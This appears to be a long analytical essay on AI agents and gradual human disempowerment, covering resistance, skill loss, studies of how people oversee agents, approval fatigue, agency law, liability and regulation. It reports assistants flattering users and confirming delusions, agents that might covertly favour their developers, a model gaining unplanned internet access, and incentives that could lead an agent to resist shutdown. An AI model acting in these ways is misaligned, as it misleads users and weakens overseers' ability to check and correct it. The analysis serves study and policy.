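Someone who accepts this argument might still expect AI to solve the problem it creates. A loyal personal assistant could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, warn its user that one clause would weaken the courts, and suggest whom to write to. Millions of assistants could negotiate with one another and organise a boycott in an afternoon. People have rarely been able to defend their common interests so easily. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among the approaches worth developing.

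A loyal assistant might also speed up people's loss of influence. If its user wants cheaper goods, it will recommend the company that has removed all its staff, and rightly so, because one customer's sacrifice would change nothing. To counter this, the assistant would have to help its user act together with others, which is harder than giving good advice. It would also face better-funded opponents if companies and governments could afford more computing power than households.

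While people have votes that count and work that others need, assistants could make both much more effective. If people had neither, even a perfect advocate could explain the situation to them but would have nothing to bargain with. This objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people still have a good deal of influence to defend.

### Whether societies would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people don't slide quietly into a future that harms them. He points to cases like the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the rioting farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. His main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that they include only feedback that worsens disempowerment and leave out feedback that slows it, such as strikes, new laws and shifts in public opinion. He expects people whose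 income depends on AI to become "AI-loyalists" and people displaced by AI to organise against them. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

Some workers are already resisting. Screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded protective rules. Axios reported that by July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Both groups are skilled and have some bargaining power, unlike the helpless onlookers in the simplest stories of disempowerment.

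Whether resistance would be enough depends on whether it keeps its strength. Let *D* be the share of important decisions that people have handed to AI. Suppose that competition adds 4 percentage points a year and that resistance takes back a tenth of whatever AI already has:

yearly change in *D* = 0.04 − 0.1 × *D*

*D* then rises towards 40% and stays there, because at that level people take back as much as they give up. But if people lose the power to resist as they lose other influence, resistance shrinks along with the share of decisions they still make:

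yearly change in *D* = 0.04 − 0.1 × *D* × (1 − *D*)

Now resistance can never take back more than 2.5 points a year, so *D* rises to 100%. If competition added only 2 points a year, *D* would settle at about 28%, but if a shock pushed it past 72%, resistance could no longer stop it from rising. The numbers are invented, but they show that Jedlička can be right about resistance in the early years and Kulveit and colleagues right about the eventual outcome.

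Timing makes resistance even harder. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Workers would then have the most bargaining power while their wages were rising and they had the least reason to complain.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people may not notice a loss of cultural influence. Someone who loses a job knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so someone whose tastes and values have shifted may feel content. Public anger may therefore not work as a safeguard. Sahoo's theory is also hard to test because it can explain both protest and contentment. Tracking how much popular culture humans make, as Sahoo proposes, would reveal a change but not whether it was harmful.

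Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before anyone revolted, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that past escapes from dangerous technologies don't guarantee another. The Luddites' direct impact was also short-lived. His paper argues convincingly that the path would be rough and would differ between countries, but it gives less reason to think that people would still have their influence at the end. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about differences between countries, because countries that hold back might lose economic power to those whose citizens have lost the most say.

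Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave a reason to doubt this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital or a court may take years to adopt a system that already works. Slow adoption would have the substantial advantage of giving people time to notice problems and pass laws. But it wouldn't reverse the trend towards less human influence, and the manufacturer in the thought experiment also changed slowly.

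### Whether handing over decisions would be a loss

Suppose AI judges convicted half as many innocent people as human judges do. Insisting on human judges would then send more innocent people to prison for the sake of a principle. People already trust pilots and surgeons with their lives without feeling disempowered, and it is fair to ask why they should reject better decision-makers for being machines.

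*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this case by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. A family whose agent manages the household budget has given up control of the details, but it may have gained control over whether it can afford a holiday. The paper also cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that control isn't always good. Self-control usually is, but control over other people is not, and some forms of control over AI might not be either.

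One practical reason for caution is that people have to assess whether the AI is deciding well, and they may lose the ability to do so once they stop making such decisions themselves. Someone with only this worry could accept AI judges if there were enough evidence that they decide well and a reliable way to remove them.

Others value self-government for its own sake. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that political authority is legitimate only if people can understand the reasons for its decisions. On this view, a city that ran perfectly under rules nobody could understand would still wrong its citizens. Chin and colleagues' definition also requires people to set the goals, but meeting that requirement is little reassurance if AI systems have shaped what people want. The case for handing control to AI systems is therefore strongest for particular tasks, where people can agree on what counts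 as a good result and can take the task back, and weakest for decisions about a society's goals.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about this question in late 2026. On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed the account and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

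Rivals had already spoken out without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides faster and better than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He holds that the same argument applies "word for word" to government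 by AI. Newsweek reported that Axios stood by its story.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to interpret. The Straits Times cites his comment in February about wanting to hand life-critical and safety-critical cases to AI, and his forecast from late 2024 that AI would lead people and tell them what to do. These remarks are compatible with his denial, because the first was about safety-critical tasks such as driving, not government, and the second predicted AI leadership without recommending it. They do make it easier to see why critics were suspicious.

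Amodei's main defence was that critics had confused AI governing people with AI doing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he wants governments, companies, individuals and society to decide together how much autonomy AI should have. He also accused rivals of praising human agency while selling ever more automation, and said that some products might have to be delayed so that workers could adapt.

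Amodei's distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern answers the charge that he wants machines to rule. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people lose influence largely by handing over tasks. The manufacturer's managers never gave an agent authority over the public, and all of them could have agreed with Amodei's statement.

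## Whether people are already ceding decisions

The manufacturer's managers are fictional, so they can't show how real people behave. Evidence about real people comes from chat logs, tests of skill, records of how programmers supervise agents, and the national accounts. Anthropic, which sells Claude and has unusually good information about how people use it, produced much of this evidence.

None of this evidence directly measures the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, a society that people can no longer steer. But their argument implies that people will come to depend on AI, supervise it less and earn a smaller share of economic output, and researchers can already look for each of these changes.

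### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers needed a definition that would fit a single chat, so they call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

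Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince the person that the land is degraded scrub, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position. It doesn't matter that the person could have written their own comment, because the definition of disempowerment concerns what happens, not what the person is able to do. Losing a skill therefore doesn't count by itself. Under this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

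The researchers could rarely tell from a chat log what a person values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. The stronger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
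|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes cases of only moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Even a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 conversations a day for an assistant that had 100 million.

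In the cases about beliefs, the assistant seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed enthusiastically with something the user already suspected, and the user came back with a bigger suspicion. In the cases about actions, users often asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative. Some sent them and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

The rates could be too low or too high. The last column probably misses many cases, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant. But severe cases are rare, so even a low error rate could inflate the figures considerably. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the highest figure in the table. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that doesn't show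 how many of its severe ratings were right.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers couldn't tell why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, except when the log showed that they had acted against their own values. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make such conversations more common without noticing.

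To support the larger argument, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and show that they handed over more decisions and found it harder to take them back. This study looked at each conversation separately, and the riskiest ones were mostly about private life, not running a company or a country.

### Skills that people stop practising

Lost skills matter here when people need them to check an AI system's work or take it over again. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at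 least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That is a large drop in a skill that saves lives. However, the examinations were not randomly assigned, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar system. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.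 The experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards, changes small enough to be chance.

The Norwegian results make a general loss of skill less likely, though they don't rule one out. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a different problem, whether people who use AI fail to acquire skills in the first place. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about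 finding errors in code. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent so long writing questions to it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach. Those who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. But Shen and Tamkin sorted only 26 people into six patterns of use, about four per pattern, and the participants chose their own approach. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study.

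Other studies have found similar patterns. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for contests. Users who showed signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The proposed explanation is that these competitions ban AI, so the people who qualify tend to be those who use it alongside practice instead of in place of it.

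A trainee buyer who lets the purchasing agent compare every quote might likewise never learn why one of them is suspiciously cheap. To support the argument about society, these losses of skill would have to last, affect the people who check AI systems, and spread so widely that a company couldn't hire someone who still had the skill. A study of people working with a code library for half an hour can't show any of this.

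### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks.

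Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and there was so much of it. Each time an agent fixed one thing, they had to check whether it had changed something else. They took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary of the changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they had no way to judge what it produced. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

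That developer did everything a rule requiring human review could ask for, and the review was still worth very little.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Seventeen interviews can't show how common either habit is, and agents now take on much longer tasks than these developers gave them.

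### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a manager to approve 500 actions a day. At one minute each, that would take 8 hours and 20 minutes without a break. The manager could finish in 50 minutes by spending six seconds on each action, or use that time to check 50 randomly chosen actions for a full minute each. If five of the 500 are bad, the sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them.

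Alternatively, a second program could flag 25 suspicious actions for the manager, who would need less than half an hour to review them, but the manager would never see a bad action that the program missed. Checking only orders above $5,000 is probably the most sensible choice if the dangerous orders are also the expensive ones.

Programmers seem to skim coding agents' requests for permission to act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%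 after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But one would expect a similar decline over a session in anyone who had to approve 50 requests in a row.

Anthropic's automated checker stopped 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic was testing its own product and chose commands that were obviously dangerous, but the gap is so wide that handing the approvals to software probably made many users safer. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in this way, through steps that are each an improvement. The example fits their account, but it could equally be an ordinary improvement in safety.

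More experienced users delegate more. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped checking each step and begun to intervene when something looked wrong. Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

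Evidence of a real loss of control would have to show that people miss errors that matter in their own jobs and can't restore human checking when they want to. Such evidence is difficult to find in software, because tests and backups can catch or undo some mistakes that a reviewer approves, whereas a payment to a fraudster is harder to undo.

### Labour's share of income

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. If AI were replacing workers throughout the economy, that share would probably fall.

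Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60% of GDP, while the figure of roughly half covers only what employers pay their employees. Estimates near 60% usually add part of what self-employed people earn, because part of a plumber's income from their own business, for example, is pay for their work. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that workers have lost ten points since the paper came out. Using gross domestic income instead of GDP makes little difference, because both measure the same total in different ways. Some published shares also leave out government or housing, which can matter more.

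Labour's share of income was falling long before companies had AI agents. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms. Tariffs can also lower the share, because the national accounts count customs duties as part of total income. The AI boom may reduce it without replacing any workers, because gross income includes depreciation and the expensive chips in data centres lose value quickly.

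The case would be stronger if the share fell furthest in the industries that use agents most, soon after they adopted them, and did not recover. The fall would also have to be much larger. Even if the share dropped by half a percentage point every year, it would take about 80 years to reach 10%. The argument therefore depends on a break with the past trend. A steady share now would offer little reassurance, because wages rise before they collapse in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use.

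Profits go to people too, though to fewer of them, so even a large fall wouldn't show by itself that people had lost influence.

### From private reliance to public loss

Even if the worrying conversations became a hundred times more common, society as a whole might still make decisions just as well, because individual mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people in a city let AI assistants decide how they vote in a referendum. If the advice is random, the two sides will typically end up about 100 votes apart. If every assistant runs on the same model and it favours one side, all 10,000 votes go to that side. The same number of people have given up the decision in both cases, but only in the second could this easily change the result.

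How closely people's choices correlate may matter more than how many people rely on AI. Sharma and colleagues measured how often Claude's users deferred to it on questions of value, but not whether its answers pushed them all in the same direction.

People could also lose influence collectively without any of them being confused, as happened at the manufacturer. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much of the kind of disempowerment they measured. The rate in their data, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about the larger argument.

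People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with agents working alone. If teams that defer to AI win because they are faster, even though their work doesn't reflect human values, deference will spread through competition. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that the more deferential teams win.

There is some evidence so far against the claim that people are already ceding decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users who seemed to be novices at a task had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge, so employers still have a reason to want people who understand the work. But experts did only slightly better than intermediates, so employers may have little reason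 to pay for the years of practice that produce an expert.

### The case that delegation frees people

A more hopeful reading is that people are giving up decisions they never wanted to make. A manager who no longer compares 40 quotes for bearings has time to consider whether the factory should make something else. On this view, people making fewer decisions is no more alarming than people doing fewer sums by hand.

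In the coding sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users who approved nearly every individual action still rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they saved their attention for the choices they cared about. More knowledgeable users got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with 5 for novices.

Decisions about "how" can be the important ones, which weakens this reading. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's researchers decided only what to find out, and the agent decided how. Counting decisions gives that choice no more weight than the choice of a file name. The split is also an average over seven months, based on a language model's judgments of transcripts. It leaves out the agents to which people have delegated most, those that run without a person in the conversation.

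### Measurements that would tell the two apart

Both readings predict more delegation, so measuring how much people delegate can't distinguish between them. They differ on whether people keep the ability to judge the work and take it back.

| Measurement | If people are losing control | If delegation is freeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the most consequential decisions, tracked over several years | The agents' share rises here too | People keep these and give up the minor ones |
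| Harmless errors planted in real work | Reviewers miss costly errors as often as trivial ones | Reviewers catch most of the costly ones |
| Regular tests without AI, with a comparison group | The skills needed for checking decline and stay low | Those skills hold up, or return with practice |
| A department working for a week without its agents | Each year it manages less | It is slower but still copes |
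| Interviews some months after a decision | People regret it or can't explain it | People understand it and would choose it again |
| What companies and governments do when many people object | They change course less and less often | They respond as much as before |

The last row comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by influence. It is also the hardest to measure, because public objections change as other conditions do, and a government may ignore people for reasons unrelated to AI. The test with planted errors would be much easier. A manufacturer could add ten false invoices a month to its manager's queue, block the payments, and know within a year whether the manager's review catches errors.

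Companies' usage records aren't enough to answer these questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) states that usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly record them using skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning but only in small groups. The records look much the same whether or not a programmer learned something while finishing a task with Claude.

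Outsiders also need access to the data. In a pilot, Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and METR each run their own analysis on about 250,000 real conversations, after its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans. This lets outsiders check the company's conclusions without being handed its users' chats. But the pilot left out business customers on team and enterprise plans, so the researchers couldn't have seen what was happening at a company like the manufacturer.

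## From these risks to rules for agents

A law could require the manufacturer to publish how many purchasing decisions its agents make and how often a person overrules them. Researchers would then have evidence they can't get from any provider's chat logs. But somebody would have to collect the figures, competitors would learn something about the business, and it isn't obvious that the public would gain enough to justify the trouble.

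Agents may make unforeseen mistakes, and thieves may be able to hijack them, but these risks alone do not show that any proposed rule would help. People fall off ladders every day, yet hardly anyone thinks that ladder owners should need a licence.

### What has to be true besides the risk

To get from a risk to a rule, an argument needs three further premises:

1. Existing law and people's own incentives leave a substantial part of the risk unmanaged.
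2. The proposed measure would reduce that part.
3. The reduction is worth more than the measure costs, including the useful work it prevents.

Suppose an extra check on the purchasing agent's payments costs $20,000 a year and prevents $50,000 in expected losses. If the manufacturer would bear all the losses, it has good reason to buy the check without any law. But if it would bear only $10,000 and its suppliers the other $40,000, it saves money by skipping the check, even though the check would leave the manufacturer and its suppliers $30,000 better off overall. Economists call the suppliers' share an externality, and it is a standard reason for a government to step in.

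A rule's scope matters as much as its content. If 1,000 companies use agents but only 100 of those agents can make payments, requiring the check everywhere would cost $20 million and prevent $5 million in losses. Requiring it only for agents that can make payments would prevent the same losses for $2 million.

The three arguments about agents depend on these premises to different degrees. An agent that orders the wrong bearings mostly hurts the company that chose it. A hijacked agent may also leak a supplier's data or attack somebody else, so its owner has too little reason to protect it. A fraudster's victims bear the whole loss. With gradual disempowerment, the loss is spread so thinly across everyone that no individual could sue over it, and no company would save much by preventing its own share.

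The evidence is strongest for ordinary errors, which companies already have the most reason to prevent, and weakest for gradual disempowerment, which they have the least reason to prevent.

Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But each company decided how long to hold back, and a pause in training doesn't affect the agents that other businesses are already running.

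### Delegation is an old problem

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues in detail for the first premise, that ordinary incentives and law will leave much of the risk unmanaged. The argument draws on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party acts for another but has different information or interests. Agency costs are what the principal loses when the agent departs from what the principal wants, plus what the principal spends on supervision. Closer supervision reduces the departures but costs more, and a principal who checked everything would gain little from delegating.

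Kolt combines this theory with the common law of agency, the rules that courts in countries such as Britain and the United States developed for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt uses the two to identify four problems that AI agents share with employees, lawyers and brokers.

The principal has less information than the agent. Before hiring a buyer, the manufacturer can't be sure how good the buyer is, and afterwards it may not be able to tell whether a good deal came from skill or luck. The same is true when it adapts a general-purpose assistant to buy bearings. The law deals with this partly by requiring human agents to tell their principals any important facts they know or should know. That duty is hard to apply to software, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what information a model has or whether it reports that information accurately.

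Instructions also leave the limits of the agent's authority unclear. In Kolt's example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which products it may sell, what it may tell customers or when it should come back and ask. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably, given what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often, but each question takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

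Loyalty is a problem even if the agent has no interests of its own. A human agent must not profit secretly from a deal made for the principal, help the other side or misuse confidential information. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, but points out that commercial companies build the most advanced ones. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. If the developer of the purchasing agent also ran a marketplace for industrial parts, the agent might check that marketplace's prices first. The same developer might also supply the sales agent on the other side of the negotiation.

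Finally, AI agents can delegate to other agents. A human agent generally may not appoint a subagent unless the principal appears to consent, or there is an emergency and the agent can't reach the principal. A similar rule would stop the purchasing agent from starting subagents whenever it was convenient. The rule would be less useful if the manufacturer clicked "allow" once, when it installed the software, without knowing what it had allowed.

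### Why an employer's remedies work less well

A company that worries about a human buyer can pay a bonus for good results, watch the buyer's work, and dismiss or sue a buyer who cheats. Kolt argues that all of these remedies are less effective when the buyer is an AI agent.

Bonuses and fines work only if the agent wants money. An AI agent has no use for a bonus unless somebody trains it to value one, and that would create a new conflict of interest. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Many human agents know how to do the job and need a reason to do it honestly, whereas an AI agent often fails because the task is unlike anything in its training, as when it misreads a British date.

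Monitoring becomes harder because agents act quickly, in large numbers and sometimes in ways that nobody expects. It is also paradoxical to ask people to check a system that a company bought because it performs better than people. Kolt sees promise in using other AI agents as monitors, but warns that these monitors have the same kinds of weakness and that people who trust them may suffer more when they fail.

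Enforcement is even weaker, because an agent has no savings to lose and no reputation that it cares about. Training it to value its freedom, so that a court could threaten to take that freedom away, would give it a reason to resist being switched off. A company can shut the agent down, but this may be very expensive if the agent runs something important.

These arguments make a persuasive case that punishing agents wouldn't work, but a weaker case that incentives fail altogether, because the people who build and use agents do care about money and reputation. If a crane drops a load, the company that operates it has to pay, which gives the company a reason to train its drivers and inspect the cables. Kolt's first premise therefore holds only if the law has trouble reaching the right people, or if those people can't prevent the harm.

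In some respects AI agents are also easier to supervise than employees. Kolt acknowledges that software can record every action automatically and that researchers can run experiments on a copy of an agent that they couldn't run on a person. The article's reasoning is legal and theoretical, so it can explain why the usual remedies may fall short, but it doesn't measure how much harm they leave unaddressed or compare that harm with the cost of new rules.

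### Who should pay for the harm

Suppose the purchasing agent sends a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. One company trained the model, another wrote the scaffolding, a third hosted the service, and the manufacturer gave the agent access to the prices. Each can plausibly blame the others, a situation lawyers call the problem of many hands.

Applying agency law mechanically to AI agents could encourage companies to supervise them less. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing often depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. If the same test applied to software, a company could reduce its liability by giving up control. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For example, a manufacturer whose AI agent leaked data might pay if it had given the agent access to files the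 agent didn't need, and the agent's developer might pay if it knew from its tests that the agent leaked data and didn't warn anyone.

Agency law also has a more useful rule, which makes a principal liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. But it usually covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. The limit may matter less if courts ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen the particular email that leaked the prices, but it could easily have foreseen that an agent with access to prices and email might leak them.

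The law holds specialists to a higher standard of care than generalists, which seems fair for a specialised purchasing agent. But Kolt worries that large developers might respond by selling only general-purpose agents and leaving the specialised ones to smaller companies with less money to make them safe.

Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a precaution that costs $100,000 and removes the risk is worth buying. But a company with only $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to buy the precaution. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers knew how to price the risk, but pricing methods are still immature, partly because nobody has good figures for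 how often agents fail.

### Matching measures to risks

The next table sets the main proposals against the three arguments. None of them covers all three well.

| Measure | Errors by the agent | Attack and misuse | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Show whose agent made the mistake, after it has happened | Help to trace honest companies' agents; criminals can leave the identifier out | Help only to count how much agents do |
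| Monitoring and logs | Can catch some errors early and explain others later | Can reveal a hijacking; miss agents that run privately on open-weight models | Can track delegation, but give power to whoever holds the records |
| Limited permissions | Cap the damage without making the agent more accurate | Cap the damage from a hijacking; don't restrain a user who sets the permissions | Keep some decisions with people until the company relaxes the limits |
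| Shutdown and rollback | Stop an error from growing and undo reversible steps | Can't recall stolen data or money that has left the bank | Work only while people can still do the job |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to take care | Reaches careless companies more easily than hidden criminals | Fails where there is no particular victim or culprit |
| Protected human roles | Catch errors if reviewers have enough time and skill | Can stop a suspicious payment, though an attacker may fool the reviewer too | Address the problem directly, at a cost and with little evidence of how well |

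Chan and colleagues describe identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as three ways to improve "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They focus on agents already in use because tests before release can't anticipate every tool a customer will connect. They also want visibility into agents that a bank or a cloud company runs only for itself.

With an identifier, the supplier can see that it is dealing with an agent and which company to contact if something goes wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests cryptographically so that a website can confirm where they came from, though the signature does not show whether a request is sensible. Identifiers are harder to manage for helper agents that exist for only a few minutes. These helpers may need a temporary identifier that records who started them, instead of a persistent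 one.

Logs are more informative, but different parties see different parts of them. The company running the agent can in principle see everything the agent produces, while the bank sees only the payment request. If the bank could also see that the new account number came from an email, it would have a strong reason to stop the transfer. But that would mean showing the bank the manufacturer's correspondence.

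Some harms become visible only when somebody combines the records of many companies. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and then assesses their work. A bias could build up over years, and each employer might see only a few odd decisions. A regulator comparing hundreds of employers could notice the pattern. No single employer would pay for logging to provide this public benefit, so this is one of the better arguments for a legal duty to keep logs.

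A company can restrict an agent without switching it off completely, by slowing it down, blocking its access to payments or making it wait for a person, and keep full shutdown for serious cases. It can also group the agent's actions so that software can reverse several at once. The manufacturer could cancel an unshipped order this way, but it couldn't undo an email that a supplier had already read.

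Protecting human roles is the least developed proposal. A law could reserve certain decisions, such as criminal sentences, for people, or require companies that run essential services to keep staff who can take over. If the manufacturer kept two trained buyers at a total cost of $160,000 a year, that would equal 0.8% of a $20 million parts bill. A company that did this alone would be at a small disadvantage to its rivals. A rule covering all companies in the country would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

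The two buyers would also make shutdown more practical. A company with nobody left to order parts can't stop a misbehaving agent for a week without serious disruption. For essential services, this reason for keeping people is easier to defend than one based on gradual disempowerment, since it depends only on agents sometimes failing.

### What governments and standards bodies ask for

In their review, Raji and Bashir described Singapore's framework, launched in Davos on 22 January 2026, as the only formal one dedicated to agentic AI. Other governments have since acted quickly. In May, China's internet regulator published a policy on agents that calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and safety certification. The table covers the texts that matter most for the three arguments.

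| Text | Legal force | Main requests | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, since updated | Guidance for companies | Few permissions, agent identities, human approval at important points, checks after release | Errors, attacks and too much trust in automation |
| Guidance on careful adoption from the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies | Advice | Caution about how agents interact and how failures spread | Security failures and unexpected behaviour |
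| EU AI Act | Binding, with most of the relevant duties limited to high-risk uses | Automatic records, human oversight, monitoring after release | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
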